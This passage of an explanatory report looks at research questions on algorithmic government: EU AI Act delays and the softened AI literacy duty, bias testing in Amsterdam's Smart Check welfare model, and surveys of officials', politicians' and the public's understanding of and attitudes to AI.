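The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply and the national bodies that would check them. Workshop participants had worried about inflexible legal codes, but in this case the legislature wrote the rules and could not set up what was needed to apply them in time. Until December 2027, people treated badly by a high-risk system must rely mostly on older law, including the GDPR.

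The same regulation removes an obstacle to research on bias. An organisation cannot easily test whether a program disadvantages an ethnic group without data on ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. It gives the example of the risk-scoring of applications for public permits.

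### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud detector

The agenda proposed using freedom of information law to obtain all the documents on a completed system and see how it changed between development and use. Journalists have done something very close to this. In 2023 a reporter at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested the code and documents for a program that Amsterdam was developing to screen welfare applications. The newsroom analysed them with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

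The city began designing the program, called Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers decided which applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check would eventually select the applications instead, and the city hoped it would flag fewer people while finding a larger proportion of real errors. Officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

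The Amsterdam team was careful because of the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over it in 2021. So the team chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The team also tried to avoid stand-ins for these, such as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity.

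They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving out nationality and gender had not prevented bias, presumably because some of the remaining characteristics correlated with them.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. This was the opposite of the model's bias, which suggests that the model did not simply copy their prejudice. The bias may have come from how cases were selected for the training data. If Dutch and foreign applicants make serious errors equally often, but caseworkers refer Dutch applicants on slight suspicion and foreigners only on strong suspicion, investigators will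 find errors in a smaller share of the Dutch files. A program trained on those files will then learn that people who resemble the foreign applicants are riskier. The reporters do not propose this mechanism, and checking it would require data on people nobody investigated.

The team then had to decide what would count as fair. Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and some are incompatible. Amsterdam chose to equalise the burden of wrongful investigation across groups. To do this, the team reweighted the training data so that errors by applicants with non-Western nationalities counted for less and errors by those with Western nationalities counted for more. In the next test, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the reporters confirmed this with their own analysis.

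Then the city tried the model on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, where the first version had been biased against men, and the city scrapped the system, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). A correction that balances a model on old files may not hold for new applicants, and the city could find this out only by using the model on real people. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, similarly says that an organisation can establish discrimination only after it has happened.

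The Amsterdam case shows well how a system changes between design and use, but it is a single, unusual case. Lighthouse Reports had spent months or even years extracting such material from other agencies, while Amsterdam handed over everything at once because it was confident that its system was fair. Rotterdam and the French social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that they had never tested their models for bias. Researchers who depend on document requests will probably learn less about authorities that have something to hide.

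Dropping Smart Check did not make the process fair either, because it left the choice to caseworkers who had their own biases. Zarsky advises comparing an algorithm with the clerk it replaces, and on the published evidence neither is clearly fairer here.

The city's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had a different objection. It persuaded the team to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the whole experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, 30 of every 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. A hypothetical program that caught 27 of them and wrongly flagged one in ten of the honest applicants would send 97 honest people to the investigators. Smart Check looked for serious errors of any kind, not only fraud, so its real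 numbers would have been less lopsided. Even so, no bias test could have met the Council's objection, because spreading needless investigations evenly between groups does not reduce their number.

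## What does the agenda ask about the people involved, and what is now known?

The agenda's other six barriers concern the politicians and officials who adopt algorithmic systems, the programmers who build them, and the public. Danaher and colleagues add the challenge of interdisciplinarity, because work on the barriers needs several disciplines that lack a common language. These headings cover 26 of the 48 questions, and the table shows the number under each.

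| Barrier or challenge | Worry | Main question | Proposed study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-utopianism (4) | Naive optimists in politics and the technology business may rush systems into use without thinking about bias and harm | How widespread is it? | Count how often politicians' speeches take up ideas from popular science |
| Techno-pessimism (5) | Pessimism about new technology may stand in the way of good systems | When is it justified? | Examine past periods of pessimism about technology in government |
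| Capacity among technologists (3) | Programmers may not know the law or their own biases, and may be hostile to outsiders | Are they aware of their biases and how these affect their code? | Find out how far coders write code to protect themselves from lawsuits |
| Capacity among public servants and representatives (7) | Politicians may lack mathematical skill, and public bodies may be bad at buying and running computer systems | Do they understand how the systems work? | Compare where graduates go to work in different countries |
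| Ethical awareness (3) | People may overlook the ethical side of algorithms that look neutral, and technology courses may neglect it | Could anyone develop ethical codes for algorithmic governance? | Write an open-source charter of algorithmic ethics |
| Privacy and informed consent (3) | Nobody fully tells citizens about the many uses of their data | Do people know how these systems use their data? | Compare standards of consent in different areas of law |
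| Interdisciplinarity (1) | Developers and subject experts work apart, so systems fail to meet legal and ethical requirements | How can collaboration succeed? | Interview students and teachers about how each discipline trains people |

Several of these studies cannot start until researchers define their subject. Danaher and colleagues say that techno-utopianism, for example, needs a definition and a clear measure. A researcher would have to compare what a minister promised with what the program achieved, because counting enthusiastic phrases in speeches would not distinguish a minister who exaggerates a program's benefits from one who praises a tax program that did recover money.

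Participants recognised the same problem with pessimism. They wanted a validated measure of it and a way to distinguish distrust of one technology from distrust of technology in general. They also proposed asking focus groups of public servants what "competence" means in their work.

### Do officials and politicians understand the systems?

In Ireland, where the group met, 18 government departments and 40 other public bodies answered questions about AI from Malcolm Byrne, a member of parliament, at the end of January 2025. Fewer than half had arranged any training in AI, according to The Irish Times' *Government departments and agencies take mixed approach to AI, survey finds* (2025). Their policies varied widely. The National Transport Authority prohibited generative AI "by default", while Teagasc, the agriculture authority, was already using large language models. A fisheries agency was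 developing AI to check its fish counters.

In May 2026 the union for senior civil servants published a survey that almost half of its 4,500 members had answered. Almost half of the respondents used AI at work at least weekly, and 68% of those using it felt inadequately trained, according to The Irish Times' *Use of artificial intelligence among senior civil servants ‘increasingly common’* (2026). The earlier figures describe what employers offered and these describe how individuals felt, so they don't show that training got worse after 2025. Members with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. But senior officials approve and oversee these systems, so even a rough figure this high is a bad sign.

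British officials have similar doubts. PoliticsHome reported that in a Prospect union survey of 3,000 members, 49% of civil servants were not confident they would get the training they needed to take advantage of technologies such as AI, while 24% were confident.

These surveys measure whether people feel trained, not whether they understand the systems. An official who feels badly prepared may understand a system's limits better than a confident colleague does. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) has a bigger sample, with 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries, but its questionnaire also does not test what they know. It covers their background, workload, use of AI, tasks and attitudes. About a third of them work in education and a fifth in healthcare, so many probably have little to do with systems that score tax returns or benefit claims.

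Most officials who answer a question about "AI" today are probably also thinking of chatbots. Someone who drafts letters well with a chatbot may still be unable to question a supplier about a fraud score. Researchers could test officials' understanding directly by giving tax inspectors a set of scored returns, some with mistakes that are visible in the file, and recording how many they catch. The test would be fairly cheap and would measure the kind of understanding that makes human review useful.

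There is less evidence about politicians. YouGov polled British MPs in 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. The poll took place only months after ChatGPT appeared, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff before designing a training programme. The IPU, the international organisation of parliaments, reports that their knowledge was uneven and their awareness of AI governance had significant gaps. If other parliaments asked the same questions, the results would allow the comparison across institutions that the agenda called for.

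### A weaker duty to train staff

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally required organisations that build or use AI systems to ensure "AI literacy" among their staff. This means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise the harm it can cause.

Legislators softened the AI literacy duty in 2026. The European Commission had wanted to drop it for organisations and require only itself and the member states to encourage literacy. The European Parliament objected, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and the final text closely follows the Parliament's compromise. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union explains in the amending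 regulation that the stricter version did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in its guide *AI literacy* that the law doesn't require organisations to use a standard course, obtain a certificate or appoint an AI officer. The regulator does advise them to keep records of what they do, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if somebody is harmed.

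The burden on small firms is a reasonable argument in the case of a bakery that uses a chatbot, but a much weaker one for a tax authority, and the same wording applies to both. The authority must consider the context and the people it uses the system on, but it could apparently comply by sending its inspectors on a suitable course without checking what they learned. The duty also covers only people who operate or use a system on an organisation's behalf. A minister who approves the purchase of a system but never uses it is probably not covered, although the Galway participants worried about that kind of decision. According to The National Law Review, the Commission said before the amendment that supervision would begin in August 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the duty has made officials more competent.

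### Optimism, pessimism and what people know

The fullest recent evidence on public attitudes comes from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In October and November 2024, they questioned 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel, and 62% of those invited took part. They included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, then weighted the results to match the population.

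They asked about eight specific uses of AI, and the answers differed enormously:

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Saw it as beneficial | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |

This partly answers the agenda's question of whether pessimism is narrow or general. Most people judge each use separately. They also hold mixed views of the same use. If 91% see facial recognition as beneficial and 39% are concerned about it, at least 30% must hold both views, and dividing the public into utopians and pessimists would misdescribe them.

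Attitudes also differed between groups. Concern about facial recognition was higher than average among Black respondents (57%) and Asian respondents (52%). People on lower incomes were more likely to think a technology's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, even after the researchers allowed for other characteristics. The Galway group had listed bad experiences, lack of knowledge, age and political engagement among the possible causes of pessimism. Income and ethnicity evidently belong on that list, though a survey taken at one moment cannot show why they matter.

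The wording of a survey question can greatly change the result. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation foundation Nesta, in which 41% believed AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. DSIT (2026), the UK government's technology department, surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026, and only 11% thought AI had no benefits for society. Both can be true, because someone may value AI in medicine and still not want it used in a benefits office. But a researcher measuring "the level of techno-pessimism" could report 11% or 41%, depending on which question they chose.

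Politicians may be more prone to the opposite fault. In the 2023 poll of MPs, 44% were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood its implications, so at least 21% were optimistic without feeling that they understood. This is closer to what the Galway group meant by naive optimism than enthusiasm alone would be, but it doesn't show that the MPs' expectations were wrong. MPs also have concerns about AI. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* describes another YouGov poll for Appraise, in which 67% of MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content.

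The agenda asks whether people know how government uses their data. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 18% had heard of AI being used in welfare decisions, which suggests that most people do not know. Even this figure may overstate what people know, since someone can have heard of a system without knowing which records it searches. The institute did not ask people whether they had been through such an assessment themselves, because they would probably find it hard to say.

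Respondents had firmer views on who should get their data, and 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing it with private companies to train AI. Yet in DSIT's survey, 79% were comfortable with public bodies using the data they collect to make better decisions and deliver services. The surveys used different methods, but it is plausible that people mind companies getting their data more than they mind public bodies analysing it.

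### What attitude surveys leave out

The welfare figures also show a limit of such surveys. If 59% were concerned about a use of AI that only 18% had heard of, at least 41% were worried about something they had just learned of from the questionnaire. Their first reaction could change in either direction once they knew more. Two years earlier, 44% had been concerned, but the researchers questioned different people each time and added Northern Ireland in the second survey, so they treat such changes only as signs of a trend.

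Respondents also stated their preferences without having to give anything up. When the researchers told them that it may not always be possible to explain an AI system's decision, only 8% said accuracy was more important than an explanation. This supports Danaher's view that people care about reasons as well as results. But a claimant who had to choose between an accurate decision today and an explained one in six weeks might answer differently.

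The agenda proposed better tools for this, including laboratory studies and vignettes, short invented cases that researchers can vary. For example, half the participants could read that a benefits office makes fewer mistakes after adopting a system whose decisions are not explained, and the other half that it makes as many as before. Comparing their answers would show how much accuracy people require before they accept decisions without reasons. Surveys of attitudes cannot settle whether pessimism is justified, though, because that depends on how the systems affect people.

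### Do ethical codes change practice?

Organisations have written many codes since 2017, which answers the agenda's question about whether anyone could develop one. Ireland issued interim guidelines for its public service in January 2024 and updated guidance on ethical use in May 2025. It remains uncertain whether such codes change how people act.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, reports an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short ethical dilemmas. Participants who were told to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, made much the same choices as the others. The study measured what people said they would do after a single reminder, so it does not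 rule out an effect from a code that an employer enforces or that students discuss for a whole term.

The Irish evidence suggests a more basic difficulty in getting guidance to the people who need it. A year after the government updated its guidelines, 49% of the senior civil servants in the union's survey said their own department or workplace lacked sufficiently clear guidelines. Many public bodies had told Byrne in 2025 that they relied on broad national documents and had not written their own. An official told to "be transparent" must still work out whether that means adding a line to a letter or publishing a model's selection factors.

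Researchers can also study codes by looking at what people do. A team from Edinburgh Napier University and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden trained software to detect AI-written text and ran it on about 4,200 proposals submitted to the Westminster parliament. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* reports that 243 of them, about 6%, contained AI-assisted passages and that no politician had disclosed this. Detectors make mistakes, and if this one wrongly flagged 2% of human writing, about 80 of the 243 would be errors. But the proportion flagged rose every year, which a constant error rate would not explain.

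Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* compares this finding with the UK government's AI Playbook, which recommends that officials be open with the public about their use of AI. The Playbook addresses officials, so the MPs were not breaking it, but the study does show that politicians did not volunteer the information. British departments likewise published few records of their algorithmic tools until they were required to. Voluntary codes seem to do little to increase disclosure, and researchers should compare them with enforced rules to find out what works.

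### What programmers know, and who writes the code

The Galway participants suspected that programmers' unconscious prejudices affect the software they write. Bo Cowgill and colleagues tested this in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), a field experiment in which about 400 AI engineers each built a program to predict how well people would do at mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the conditions, including the quality of the training data. Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. The researchers also tested the engineers for implicit bias about gender and careers. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with less implicit bias wrote fairer programs.

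The experiment covered only one prediction task, and psychologists dispute how well such tests capture prejudice. Still, it suggests that the agenda's question about self-awareness may be less important than whether programmers know how their data was collected. Amsterdam's welfare program is consistent with this, since its bias may well have come from how caseworkers had chosen past investigations. Diverse teams had a different advantage in the experiment, because programmers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors and averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy.

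To measure legal knowledge, the agenda proposes tests and quizzes, along with research on how far programmers build changes in the law into their code. The second idea is better because programmers who would pass a quiz may still work for a company whose lawyers have decided to contest a rule, as Dun & Bradstreet did when it refused to explain a credit score. Article 4 covers the staff of companies that build AI systems as well as those that use them, and the Bundesnetzagentur recommends that their training include legal and ethical aspects. Researchers could therefore compare the same team's code before and after a course.

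Researchers would also have to establish who wrote the code. The agenda suggests watching programmers on live video or at hackathons, which made sense in 2016, when a person typed nearly every line. Many programmers now have AI write code for them. When AI writes most of the code, a video of the programmer would show mainly instructions and corrections, and could miss the AI's choices about which factors to include or how to treat missing data. An observer would need the instructions, the AI's successive drafts and a record of what the programmer changed or accepted without reading.
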